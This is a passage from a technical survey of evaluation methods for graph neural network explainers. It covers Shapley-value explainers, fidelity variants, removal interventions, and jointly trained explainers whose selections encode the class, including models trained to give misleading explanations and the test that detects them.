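An explanation can still lead a person to a fault in the model's code, which is how the error in TGAT's handling of time, described in the previous section, was found. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf developed two explainers that need only the model's outputs. The first treats each past event as a player and estimates its Shapley value by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for many subsets of events. Unlike most of the scores discussed so far, this value shows whether an event pushed the prediction up or down.

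The second explainer divides an event's score among its features, its timestamp and the information that its source node passes on. Ordinary Shapley values for these parts wouldn't generally add up to the event's own value, so Sussek and Heindorf use Owen values, which extend Shapley values to players that belong to groups. Each part's Owen value measures how much that part adds to the Shapley value of its event, and the parts' values add up to the event's Shapley value.

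In the synthetic dataset, a node B always had an event with a node H one step before the prediction, and H had no earlier events. This event always had the same features and timing, so it shouldn't have helped the model tell one time from another. Yet the first explainer consistently gave it a high score. The second explainer showed that most of the score came from what H passed on, although H had no history and all its features were zero. This led Sussek and Heindorf to inspect the attention code, where they found the padding events with a timestamp of zero. These normally receive very little attention, but when a node has no real neighbours, they receive all of it.

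The explainer showed where the problem was, but a person had to read the code to find the cause. It also helped that the researchers already knew something was wrong, because the model had succeeded at a task that should have been impossible. On ordinary data, they might have taken a high score for H as a discovery about the network.

The fault also affects how explainers are scored. All the tested explainers showed a sharp drop in fidelity for very small explanations, which Chen and Ying had also reported. The drop disappeared when Sussek and Heindorf replaced missing events with an average event instead of deleting them, and it didn't occur in one-layer models. Both observations are consistent with deleted events leaving nodes without neighbours, which activates the padding. However, replacing an event with an average one preserves the information that two nodes interacted.

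### Why published scores disagree

T-GNNExplainer's reported fidelity can be negative in one paper and positive in another, and both can be correct, because fidelity can be measured in different ways. Sussek and Heindorf's results show this, since they scored the same explainers with several measures. Their signed measure is the logit change used by Xia and colleagues, which counts extra confidence as a gain. Their absolute measure counts any change in probability as a loss. The table gives T-GNNExplainer's area under the curve for each measure, where higher is better, and its rank among four explainers.

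| Dataset | Missing events | Signed logit fidelity | Rank | Absolute fidelity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOC | deleted | −1.23 | 4 | −0.32 | 4 |
| MOOC | replaced by average | +0.77 | 1 | −0.24 | 4 |
| Wikipedia | deleted | +0.76 | 1 | −0.13 | 4 |
| Wikipedia | replaced by average | +3.70 | 1 | −0.09 | 4 |
| Reddit | deleted | −2.13 | 4 | −0.23 | 4 |
| Reddit | replaced by average | −1.70 | 4 | −0.17 | 4 |

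On MOOC, the sign of T-GNNExplainer's fidelity and its rank both depend on how the evaluator removes events. On Wikipedia, it is the best of the four methods by signed fidelity and the worst by the absolute measure, because its explanations make the model more confident. On Reddit, its signed fidelity is negative with either removal method, but a different target model or set of candidate events could change that.

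The candidates also determine what "sparsity" means. In the code that Sussek and Heindorf used, T-GNNExplainer chooses among 20 random events and leaves all the others in the graph. Suppose a prediction draws on 840 events and the explainer keeps five of its 20 candidates. It has kept 25 percent of the candidates, but 825 of the 840 events the model receives, or 98 percent. Sussek and Heindorf measure sparsity against all the events the model receives, so T-GNNExplainer's curve stays flat until about 80 percent, and the area under the curve is a weak measure of how well it finds small explanations. They also replaced its navigator with random choices so that it would work with more types of model, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

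Percentages make comparisons harder still. Li and colleagues report that GRExplainer improved fidelity on MOOC by 35,440 percent over the best baseline. A rise from 0.01 to 3.554 or from 0.0001 to 0.03554 would give this figure, so it mostly indicates that the baseline was close to zero. Running times also vary. T-GNNExplainer took about 110 seconds per explanation in Sussek and Heindorf's tests on Wikipedia, but 3 to 10 seconds in those of Xiong and colleagues, who used different data and hardware.

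TempME has been hard to reproduce. Sussek and Heindorf had to reconstruct part of its preprocessing from disabled lines in the public code, and their results differed from the published curves. Xiong and colleagues left TempME out of their comparison because of known problems with the code. Low scores for TempME in later papers may therefore be due as much to the reconstruction as to the idea of scoring motifs.

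## How explanations are scored, and what the scores depend on

T-GNNExplainer's rank among its rivals depended on how the evaluator removed events, and explainers for static graphs have the same problem. Nobody has a record of the edges a trained model relied on, so every score uses a substitute. Funke and colleagues list three dominant kinds of test, each with its own simplifying assumptions. Some tests compare the explanation with a planted motif, some run the trained model, unchanged, on altered graphs, and some remove edges and retrain the model.

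### A missed motif can be the model's doing

PGExplainer's low scores on a GCN could mean that the explainer failed or that the model had learned a different rule, and the same doubt applies to every planted-motif test. High test accuracy doesn't rule out a different rule, because several rules can produce the same labels.

In BA-2motifs, for example, the label depends on whether a graph contains a house, which has six edges, or a cycle, which has five. Consider three invented models that classify every graph correctly:

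- The motif model responds to the whole house or the whole cycle.
- The half-house model responds to three of the house's six edges and returns "cycle" if they are missing.
- The counting model responds to the total number of edges. This works if all the background graphs have the same number of edges, because a house adds one more edge than a cycle.

The table shows the AUC, measured against the planted motif, of a hypothetical perfect explainer that gives the same high score to every edge the model relies on and the same low score to every other edge. Ties count as half.

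| Model | House graphs | Cycle graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Motif model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half-house model | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Counting model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The half-house model labels a graph "cycle" because it contains no house. No edge corresponds to that absence, so the explainer has nothing to highlight. An accurate explanation of such a model could therefore score an AUC as low as the 0.566 that PGExplainer gets for the GCN.

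Faber and colleagues set out pitfalls of this kind in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Their code runs the experiments on three datasets called infection, community and saturation. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, take up three of the pitfalls:

- **Redundant evidence.** In an infection task, two chains of contacts may each be enough to explain why a person is ill. A model may use either chain, and a benchmark that accepts only one of them will mark some correct explanations wrong.
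- **Weak models.** In Luo and colleagues' extended tests, the GCN classified only 71 percent of the BA-Community test nodes correctly, so it can't have followed the planted rule everywhere.
- **Trivial answers.** Most edges at a house node in BA-Shapes belong to the house. A method that ignores the model and picks the nearest edges can therefore recover much of the motif.

### GraphXAI's response

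Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI, a library of datasets, explainers and scores, to avoid these pitfalls. It includes ShapeGGen, which generates a large graph from many small ones, each grown around a copy of a motif. A node's label is the number of motifs that overlap its direct neighbourhood, minus one. In the base version, which has over 10,000 nodes, one or two house-shaped motifs overlap each node's neighbourhood, so the labels are 0 and 1. ShapeGGen also adds node features, some of them correlated with the label, and records which nodes, edges and features make up the correct explanation.

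GraphXAI allows for several correct explanations of one prediction. It measures the overlap with each of them by the Jaccard index and keeps the best result:

overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the correct edges the explainer returned, FP the incorrect edges it returned, and FN the correct edges it missed. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, A and B, with two bonds each, and an explainer returns A and one stray bond. If the only correct answer in the benchmark is A and B together, the score is 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.40. If A alone also counts as correct, the score is 2/(2 + 1 + 0) = 0.67.

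This deals with redundancy as long as the list of accepted answers is complete. Agarwal and colleagues also claim that ShapeGGen avoids the problem of weak models, which is harder to accept because a model could still predict many labels from the correlated features without using the houses. Absence matters here too, since a node has label 0 partly because no second house is nearby, and an explanation made of existing edges can't show that.

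Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers, and none did well on every measure. SubgraphX was the best on average on the ShapeGGen graphs, with an accuracy about two and a half times that of the other methods. The explainers did poorly when the correct explanation was large. Unfaithfulness was measured on a scale from 0 to 1 by how far the model's output probabilities move when the model receives only the explanation. Average unfaithfulness was 0.75 with houses as the motif and about 60 percent lower with triangles. For node features, the best method's faithfulness was only 0.001 better than that of random explanations.

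In another test, the labels depended strongly on a protected attribute, a stand-in for a feature such as gender or race. Most explainers returned similar explanations after the researchers flipped this attribute, so a user who relied on them could have missed the bias. This conclusion assumes that the model learned the biased rule, which is likely given the strong correlation.

There is also evidence in favour of scoring explanations against planted motifs. Tan and colleagues ranked explainers by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency, which requires only the model's outputs, and compared this ranking with one based on the known explanations. The two rankings had a strong positive correlation on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules, as one would expect if the models had learned the intended rules. This gives some support to scores based on known explanations for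 these three datasets, but the rankings may not agree for a model that learned something else.

### How removal distorts Fid+ and Fid−

Fid+ and Fid− can be computed without a known correct explanation, but they run the model on graphs with parts removed, so they face the same distribution shift that affects explainers during training. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that good test accuracy guarantees good predictions only on typical graphs. An explanatory subgraph may never occur by itself in the data.

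*GInX-Eval* gives an example from the MUTAG molecules. When the researchers cut the correct explanations out of toxic molecules, the model's embeddings of these fragments resembled those of non-toxic molecules, and the model then classified the fragments as non-toxic, although chemists consider them toxic.

The same work compares fidelity scores for three reference rankings of the edges: the known explanation, its exact inverse and a random order. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The known explanation scored only about 0.5 on every dataset except Benzene. On BA-2motifs, the random order scored highest of all the methods tested. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs, the inverse did best. The top three methods also differed between soft and hard removal on every dataset except Benzene.

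These results show that the two kinds of test can disagree badly, but they do not show which one is wrong. The shift may have distorted the fidelity score, or the models may have relied on something other than the known explanation.

### Removing edges at random: Robust Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues reduce the shift by making smaller changes to the graph. Their robust scores average the model's output over random samples:

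Robust Fid+ = f(full graph) − average of f(full graph without a random share α₁ of the explanation's edges)

Robust Fid− = f(full graph) − average of f(explanation plus a random share α₂ of the other edges)

Robust Fid+ draws each edge independently with probability α₁ and removes the drawn edges, while Robust Fid− uses probability α₂ and keeps them. (α is the probability of drawing an edge, although the paper calls it an erasure probability.) With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the formulas give the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes, so there is no distribution shift, but every explanation scores zero. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9 and drew 50 samples.

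The classifier in the earlier distribution shift example added 3 for a carbon skeleton and 4 for a nitro group, and returned σ(s − 5), where s is the total. Here, each of the skeleton's ten bonds adds 0.3, and each of the nitro group's two bonds adds 2. The table compares three possible explanations, and lower scores are better.

| Explanation | Bonds | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nitro bonds | 2 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
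| One nitro bond and eight skeleton bonds | 9 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Two skeleton bonds | 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Ordinary Fid− ranks the nine-bond explanation above the complete nitro group because the nine-bond explanation contains more of the skeleton that the model normally receives. Robust Fid− ranks the nitro group first, since most of the skeleton is present in every case, but its signal is weaker. The true gap between the top two explanations is only 0.007, while the estimate for the nine-bond explanation has a standard error of about 0.02 with 50 samples. Ranking them reliably would require more samples or an average over many molecules.

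Zheng and colleagues prove that their combined score (Robust Fid+ minus Robust Fid−) ranks explanations correctly in an idealized case. They assume that a model matches the best possible classifier with probability (1/(d + 1))^δ, where d is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph. With δ = 0.5, for example, a difference of three edges lowers this probability from 1 to 0.5. The proof also requires large graphs and a very small δ.

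The experiments tested whether each score got worse as the known motif was damaged in controlled steps. They removed up to 90 percent of the motif's edges, added up to 90 percent of the other edges, and measured the damage by counting the differences from the original motif. The table shows how closely the ranking by score matches the ranking by damage, using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It should be −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

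| Dataset and model | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles, GCN | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid, GCN | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs, GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles, GIN | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid, GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| BA-2motifs, GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
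| MUTAG, GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

GIN is the graph isomorphism network, which adds up the incoming messages. In seven of the eight cases, the correlations for the robust scores are close to perfect, while those for the ordinary scores are often weak or have the wrong sign. But Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation at a fixed level of added edges and averaged the results. The test therefore shows that the robust scores detect missing motif edges, but it doesn't show that they penalize superfluous ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant explanations remain a problem for all the fidelity scores.

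The exception, GIN on Tree-Grid, is hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, an architecture designed for graph classification, generalizes poorly to this node task. If so, the model may not have relied on the grids, and the fidelity scores could be correct even where they conflict with the planted motif. The experiment can't settle this because it uses the motif as the standard of correctness.

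### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with the shift is to let the model adapt to the altered graphs. *GInX-Eval* removes the top share t of an explainer's edges from all the graphs, fine-tunes the trained model on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The score is

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top share t

A high score means that the removed edges contained information the model couldn't replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to losses that occur early:

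EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the whole drop comes from the first 10 percent of the edges, EdgeRank is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30. If it all comes between 80 and 90 percent, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The researchers applied this procedure to six graph-classification datasets and a dozen explainers. In most cases, existing explainers did no better than random rankings. The gradient methods were among the weak ones and scored below GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and most of the methods that train a network to produce explanations. These results contradict earlier rankings based on fidelity.

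These results do not show that the weaker explainers misdescribed the original model, because fine-tuning changes the model. If the original model relied on a carbon ring that always accompanies a nitro group, an explainer would be correct to return the ring. But once the ring is removed, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the nitro group instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a low score. *GInX-Eval* notes a related effect among correlated edges, where accuracy may hold steady until the last of them is removed and then drop suddenly.

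The removal can also reveal the label. If an explainer selects nitro bonds in mutagenic molecules and almost nothing in harmless ones, the mutagenic molecules lose more bonds. A fine-tuned model can then learn that missing bonds indicate mutagenicity and remain accurate because the explainer found the right bonds.

*GInX-Eval* presents the procedure as a way to learn how informative explanations are and to check the known explanations that come with a dataset. It doesn't recommend it as a routine benchmark, because retraining at every level of removal takes too much computation. Checking the known explanations is sensible, since one that can be removed without reducing accuracy is a poor standard for judging explainers.

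*F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning, but as part of a fidelity score. If the evaluator fine-tunes on graphs with randomly removed edges, the pattern of removal can't reveal the label, and one adapted model can be used to compare all the explainers. The adapted model is still not the one that made the original prediction, so anyone explaining a deployed model has to check that the two behave alike on intact graphs.

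### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that removing an edge can mean two different things. An evaluator can delete the edge, so that the model recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as the number of neighbours, or silence it by setting its message to zero and leaving the structure unchanged. All the tests above treat removal as a single, well-defined operation.

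The difference matters when a layer scales its messages. Suppose node v has three neighbours, a, b and c, which send it the messages 3, 3 and 6. The layer divides each message by the number of neighbours and adds the results.

| | Coefficient of c's message | Value at v |
|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 1/3 | 4 |
| a and b deleted | 1 | 6 |
| a and b silenced | 1/3 | 2 |

Deleting the edges from a and b leaves c as v's only neighbour, so c's message gets full weight. Silencing them leaves v with three neighbours, so c's message keeps its old coefficient. If the model's output rises with the value at v, the edges from a and b look like evidence against the prediction under deletion, but evidence for it under silencing.

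Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions are equivalent if every layer meets two conditions. Adding a message of zero must not change the aggregate, and the coefficients of the remaining messages must not depend on which edges exist. GIN meets both conditions because it sums unscaled messages. A GCN violates the condition on coefficients because it scales messages according to the number of edges at each node. GATv2, a graph attention network, also violates it because its attention weights must sum to 1 over the neighbours. Mean aggregation violates the condition on zero messages because a neighbour whose message is zero still counts in the denominator.

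#### Testing two rankings under both interventions

An explainer also alters the model while it constructs an explanation, so the choice between deleting and silencing edges arises even before evaluation. To measure the effect of this choice, Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which gives each edge a gate, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up the output's sensitivity to each gate along the way. The method ranks edges by the effect of deleting them if the gates are placed before the scaling step, and by the effect of silencing them if the gates are placed on the messages after scaling.

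They then scored both rankings under both interventions. Each score is the area under a curve that plots the drop in the predicted class's logit against the share of top-ranked edges removed, from 10 to 50 percent. They ranked each direction of an edge separately because message passing uses two directed connections for every undirected edge. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they used 40 trained models (ten random seeds at each of four depths) and up to 50 test graphs per model.

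In the nine combinations with GIN, which served as a control, the interventions agreed to within 0.00001 on the logit, as the proof implies. Of the combinations with GCN and GATv2, 11 were usable. The rest involved models for the Tox21 toxicity dataset that almost always predicted the same class. The table shows five of the 11. A positive number means the ranking designed for that intervention did better than the other one.

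| Dataset and model | Deletion ranking's lead under deletion | Silencing ranking's lead under silencing |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking had higher fidelity under its own intervention, so an evaluator could reverse the result by switching interventions. In a tenth, Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking was ahead under both, but its lead was much larger under silencing. In the last, BA-2motifs, the intervention's average effect on the rankings' relative fidelity was not distinguishable from zero. The effect was positive for two-layer models and negative for deeper ones.

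Other choices also changed the results. Measuring the probability of the predicted class instead of its logit still gave ten of the 11 combinations, but not the same ten. Removing both directions of each edge together gave all 11.

The widely used PyTorch Geometric library applies GNNExplainer's mask to the messages after scaling, which amounts to silencing. A user who then computes Fid+ by deleting the top edges tests the explanation with a different intervention from the one that produced it. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same GNNExplainer ranking had clearly different scores under silencing and deletion. On BA-2motifs, silencing had a larger effect on the logit, but deletion had a larger effect on the probability.

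The GNNExplainer results are more tentative than those for Integrated Gradients. Restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and a pilot study with up to 1,600 rounds of optimization found no point at which the rankings stabilized. When Di Mauro and colleagues built separate GNNExplainer masks for deletion and silencing, each mask did better than the other under its own intervention in only four combinations.

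Di Mauro and colleagues also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX at equal explanation size. Deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted label more often in seven of the nine combinations they completed. SubgraphX had a large lead in its original paper, but the two comparisons use different scores and models, and Di Mauro and colleagues decline to rank the methods overall based on theirs.

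Neither intervention is correct in general. Deletion is suited to asking what the model would predict if two atoms were not bonded, but it can create chemically impossible molecules. Silencing is suited to asking which messages carried the information, but it can produce internal values that never occurred in training. The study covers only graph classification, and its three usable combinations with GATv2 all involve molecules, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. However, the same ambiguity exists in any model that rescales messages when an edge disappears, as the example with three neighbours shows without an experiment.

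### Scores that can't detect superfluous edges

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) fit the existing scores into one template. Each score is defined by a set of allowed changes to the graph and a measure of how much the output changes in response. They prove that using a different set of allowed changes can, by itself, alter a score by as much as its whole range, depending on the model and the graph.

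Their experimental evidence for this is weaker than the proof. They compared the sufficiency of explanations from three self-interpretable models on a synthetic dataset, Motif2. When they altered the rest of the graph by removing random edges and sometimes substituting parts of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. When they only removed random edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT scored 84. The standard deviations were between 1 and 3, so this reversal could be due to chance.

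A more serious problem is that Fid+ can fail to penalise superfluous edges. In a long chain of nodes, a one-layer model's prediction at the end node depends only on that node and its direct neighbour, so a correct explanation contains only the edge between them. A bad explanation that contains the entire chain gets the same Fid+, because removing either explanation cuts the end node off from its neighbour and produces the same output.

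Robust Fid+ also fails to penalize explanations padded with irrelevant edges. If it removes each edge with probability 0.3, an explanation's one relevant edge is removed in 30 percent of the samples, however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. With one deletion, the probability of deleting the relevant edge is 1 for an explanation of one edge, 0.2 for five edges and 0.05 for 20, so padding lowers the score.

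The number of edges deleted from an explanation shouldn't depend on the size of the graph being explained. If the number is 10 percent of the graph's edge count, an explanation with one relevant and one useless edge loses one edge in a ten-edge graph, and the probability that it is the relevant one is 1/2. In a 20-edge graph the explanation loses both edges, so the relevant one is always removed, although the explanation is no better. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base the number on the average graph size in the dataset. For GSAT on Motif2, enlarging the explanation from the top 30 percent of edges to the top 90 percent lowered their necessity score from 54 to 34, while Robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

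They combine necessity and sufficiency with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. The harmonic mean still needs a necessity score that counts superfluous edges. With their scaling and the ordinary fidelity drops in the nitro-group molecule, the harmonic mean is 0.74 for the full molecule, 0.73 for A and B together, and 0.07 for A alone.

A perfect score is not a useful target either. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for GNNs whose layers never map different neighbourhoods to the same vector, only the full computation graph is perfectly faithful. That graph is the same whatever the model has learned, so it doesn't explain the model's prediction. On two datasets, one of molecules and one of sentences, they also found that self-interpretable models gave nearly equal scores across the entire graph. Low fidelity for a small explanation may therefore mean that the prediction has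 no small explanation, rather than that the explainer failed to find it.

### What a fidelity figure has to state

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers report the intervention, the output they measured, the class it refers to, and the unit they removed with every fidelity figure. Azzolin and colleagues' results are a reason to report the sampling rule as well when researchers remove only part of the explanation or its surroundings. The other comparisons show that researchers also need to report the size of the explanation, whether the model was frozen or fine-tuned, and the score for the same number of random edges.

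A complete statement, with invented numbers, could read: "In a frozen three-layer GCN, we deleted the top 10 percent of bonds in both directions and recomputed the node degrees. The probability of the originally predicted class fell by 0.31 on average over 50 test molecules, compared with 0.12 when we deleted the same number of random bonds. When we instead silenced the top bonds without recomputing the degrees, it fell by 0.14." A reader who saw only the 0.31 figure would conclude that the explainer had found bonds whose messages matter a great deal. The 0.14 figure suggests that much of the drop came from rescaling the remaining messages.

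## Why a subgraph that preserves the prediction may not be the model's reason

A fidelity figure can show that a subgraph is enough to reproduce the model's prediction, but not that the model relied on that subgraph. Other subgraphs may be enough too, the chosen one may work only because the rest of the graph is missing, and the explainer may return a different one the next time it runs.

### Several subgraphs that would each do

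In the invented molecule with two nitro groups, A and B are each sufficient for the prediction, so an explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient subgraph returns only one of them, say A. A chemist who takes A to be the reason might remove it to make the molecule harmless, but the classifier would still return 0.91.

Many equally small subgraphs can preserve the same prediction. In the invented payment model with four equal neighbours, any two of the four edges are enough to preserve the label "fraudulent", so there are six equally small explanations. A model that needed any ten of 20 such edges would have 184,756 such explanations.

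One remedy is to report several explanations, as Zorro does by repeating its search. But each new explanation has to avoid every edge already used, so in the payment model the search finds only two of the six pairs. If a prediction needs the ring plus either nitro group A or nitro group B, and the first explanation is the ring with A, the ring's edges are no longer available and the search stops without finding the ring with B.

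A shorter summary is the set of edges shared by every sufficient subgraph. If adding edges to a sufficient subgraph never makes it insufficient, an edge belongs to this set exactly when deleting it alone changes the label, so one model run per edge finds the whole set. In the nitro-group molecule the set is empty, so the user at least learns that no single edge was indispensable. Trained models can violate the assumption. Kosan and colleagues found that larger explanations don't always preserve more predictions, for example with PGExplainer on MUTAG, because the effect of adding an edge depends on the edges already there.

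The other remedy is to report a score for every part. The Shapley values of the two nitro groups, 0.438 each, show that both matter, but not that either is sufficient. A second classifier that ignores the ring and returns 0.93 when both groups are present and 0.05 otherwise would give each group a Shapley value of 0.44, although neither is sufficient. Running the models on A alone distinguishes them, since the first returns 0.90 and the second 0.05. It therefore makes sense to use scores to find the few parts that matter and then run the model on their combinations, which takes only 16 runs for four parts.

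### Selections that carry the class

An explainer can also preserve predictions by using its choice of edges as a code for the class. The trivial solution to the information bottleneck objective did this by selecting a carbon–carbon bond for every mutagenic molecule and a carbon–hydrogen bond for every harmless one, although every molecule contains both. Suppose only the mutagenic molecules contain a nitro group. A selector network can detect the group in the full molecule and return the bond assigned to that class, and a second network that learns to predict from these selections will be right every time.

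PGExplainer's network has the information needed to do this. For a prediction at node v, every edge score depends on v's full-graph embedding, from which the target model computes the label. In graph classification, an edge's score can reflect the class only if the evidence for the class lies within the message-passing range of the edge's endpoints.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the general argument. It studies amortized explainers, which train one selector for many predictions, as parametric explainers do for graphs. Some of these methods, including L2X and INVASE, train a new predictor together with the selector. The paper proves that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such a method selects at most one feature per input. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the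 position of one selected pixel can easily encode which of ten digits the selector recognized.

Their experiment on handwritten digits shows this happening. They score each method with both its own predictor and EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. EVAL-X never receives the selector's choices during training, so it can't learn the code. Their own explainer, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections. The control, BASE-X, is a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

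| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4 percent is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Some of the drop may occur because EVAL-X has rarely received an image with only one visible pixel, but nobody could read a digit from one pixel.

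With joint training, an explanation can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose a scan and pass only that scan to the predictor, which can infer from the choice whether troponin was abnormal. The explanation then includes the scan but not the troponin value that determined its selection. On three synthetic datasets with a feature that plays the role of troponin, the jointly trained methods selected that feature in 24 to 62 percent of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

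### Self-explaining models that hide what they use

This problem applies directly to GSAT and other self-interpretable GNNs, because they train their selector and classifier together. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, construct a task in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. A model's selector can count the red and blue nodes, then return the green node as the explanation for class 0 or the violet node for class 1. The classifier only has to map that colour to the label. The model classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations leave out the red and blue nodes that determine the class.

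Five self-interpretable methods, including GSAT, can provably reach the lowest possible expected loss while giving uninformative nodes as explanations. Size penalties make this problem worse, because a single uninformative node is the smallest non-empty explanation. Swapping green and violet gives a model that also predicts perfectly but has the opposite explanations.

The researchers then trained three architectures on four datasets to produce explanations chosen in advance, such as background pixels for images and punctuation for film reviews. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models' explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. A company that controls the training could therefore sell a model that relies on a protected attribute while customers see an innocuous explanation.

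Fidelity scores can miss this. Given only the green node, the model counts no red and no blue nodes, treats the tie as class 0 and repeats its prediction, so Fid− finds nothing wrong. Scores that remove only edges also find nothing, because the model counts nodes. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which adds parts of the original graph back to the explanation in many combinations and records the largest change in the output:

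EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

Here R is the explanation, G is the full graph, f is the whole model and d measures the difference between two outputs. Adding a few blue nodes to the green one changes the prediction, so the explanation fails.

Testing every altered graph G′ would take too long, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 per explanation. Wherever another score rejected almost none of the deliberately false explanations, EST rejected about half or more. With more altered graphs, its rejection rate rose to about 65 percent, while the other scores either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17 percent. EST still misses a good share of the false explanations. It can also reject a sound explanation if one of the altered graphs is so unusual that the model's output on it means little. Azzolin and colleagues accept that risk to miss fewer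 false explanations.

False explanations also arose without manipulation. On images of digits, SMGNN, another self-interpretable model, was 87 percent accurate while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5 percent of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits on the same images, and EST rejected only 2.4 percent of its explanations. The researchers had tuned the models towards small explanations and, for one architecture, lowered the share of nodes it could keep to 1 or 10 percent, so failures may be rarer under ordinary settings. Because EST doesn't penalize superfluous parts, it also accepted all of GSAT's explanations of film reviews, each of which was the entire sentence.

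### When the target model is frozen

The proofs about codes assume that the classifier learns what the selections mean. PGExplainer's target model is frozen, so the proofs don't apply to it directly. But a code can still work by accident, because explainers that keep the original predictor run it on inputs unlike its training data. Jethani and colleagues object to such explainers because of this distribution shift.

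Take the same molecules again, with a frozen model that returns σ(s) as the probability of "mutagenic", where

s = 2 − 4h + 4n

Here h is 1 if a carbon–hydrogen bond is present, n is 1 if a nitro group is present, and each is 0 otherwise. The model's output does not depend on the carbon–carbon bond.

| Input | s | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| Full mutagenic molecule | 2 | 0.88 |
| Full harmless molecule | −2 | 0.12 |
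| Carbon–carbon bond alone | 2 | 0.88 |
| Carbon–hydrogen bond alone | −2 | 0.12 |
| Nitro group alone | 6 | 0.998 |

An explainer that keeps the carbon–carbon bond for mutagenic molecules and the carbon–hydrogen bond for harmless ones reproduces both probabilities exactly. For a mutagenic molecule, PGExplainer's loss as written is 0.37 for the carbon–carbon bond and 0.72 for the nitro group, because the nitro group alone makes the model more confident than the full molecule does. The size penalty also favours the single bond. (GNNExplainer's loss rewards extra confidence and would favour the nitro group here.) The user would see the molecule's mutagenicity attributed to a bond that the model ignores and that every harmless molecule contains.

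The training data can't rule out this formula, though it may look contrived. Every molecule contains a carbon–hydrogen bond, so a model with s = −2 + 4n makes the same predictions on all of them. The two models differ only on fragments, and an explainer feeds the model fragments.

EST detects this case, and a user can apply it to a frozen model by running the model on the explanation plus various parts of the rest of the graph. Adding the carbon–hydrogen bond to the carbon–carbon bond changes the output from 0.88 to 0.12, so the carbon–carbon bond fails as an explanation. With the nitro group in place, adding other parts of the molecule never moves the output by more than 0.12 from its original value or changes the label. The carbon–hydrogen bond also passes as the explanation of a harmless molecule, although the real reason is the absence of a nitro group.

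More than one explanation of a prediction can pass. In the molecule with two nitro groups, A passes easily, with a largest change of 0.05, and so does B.

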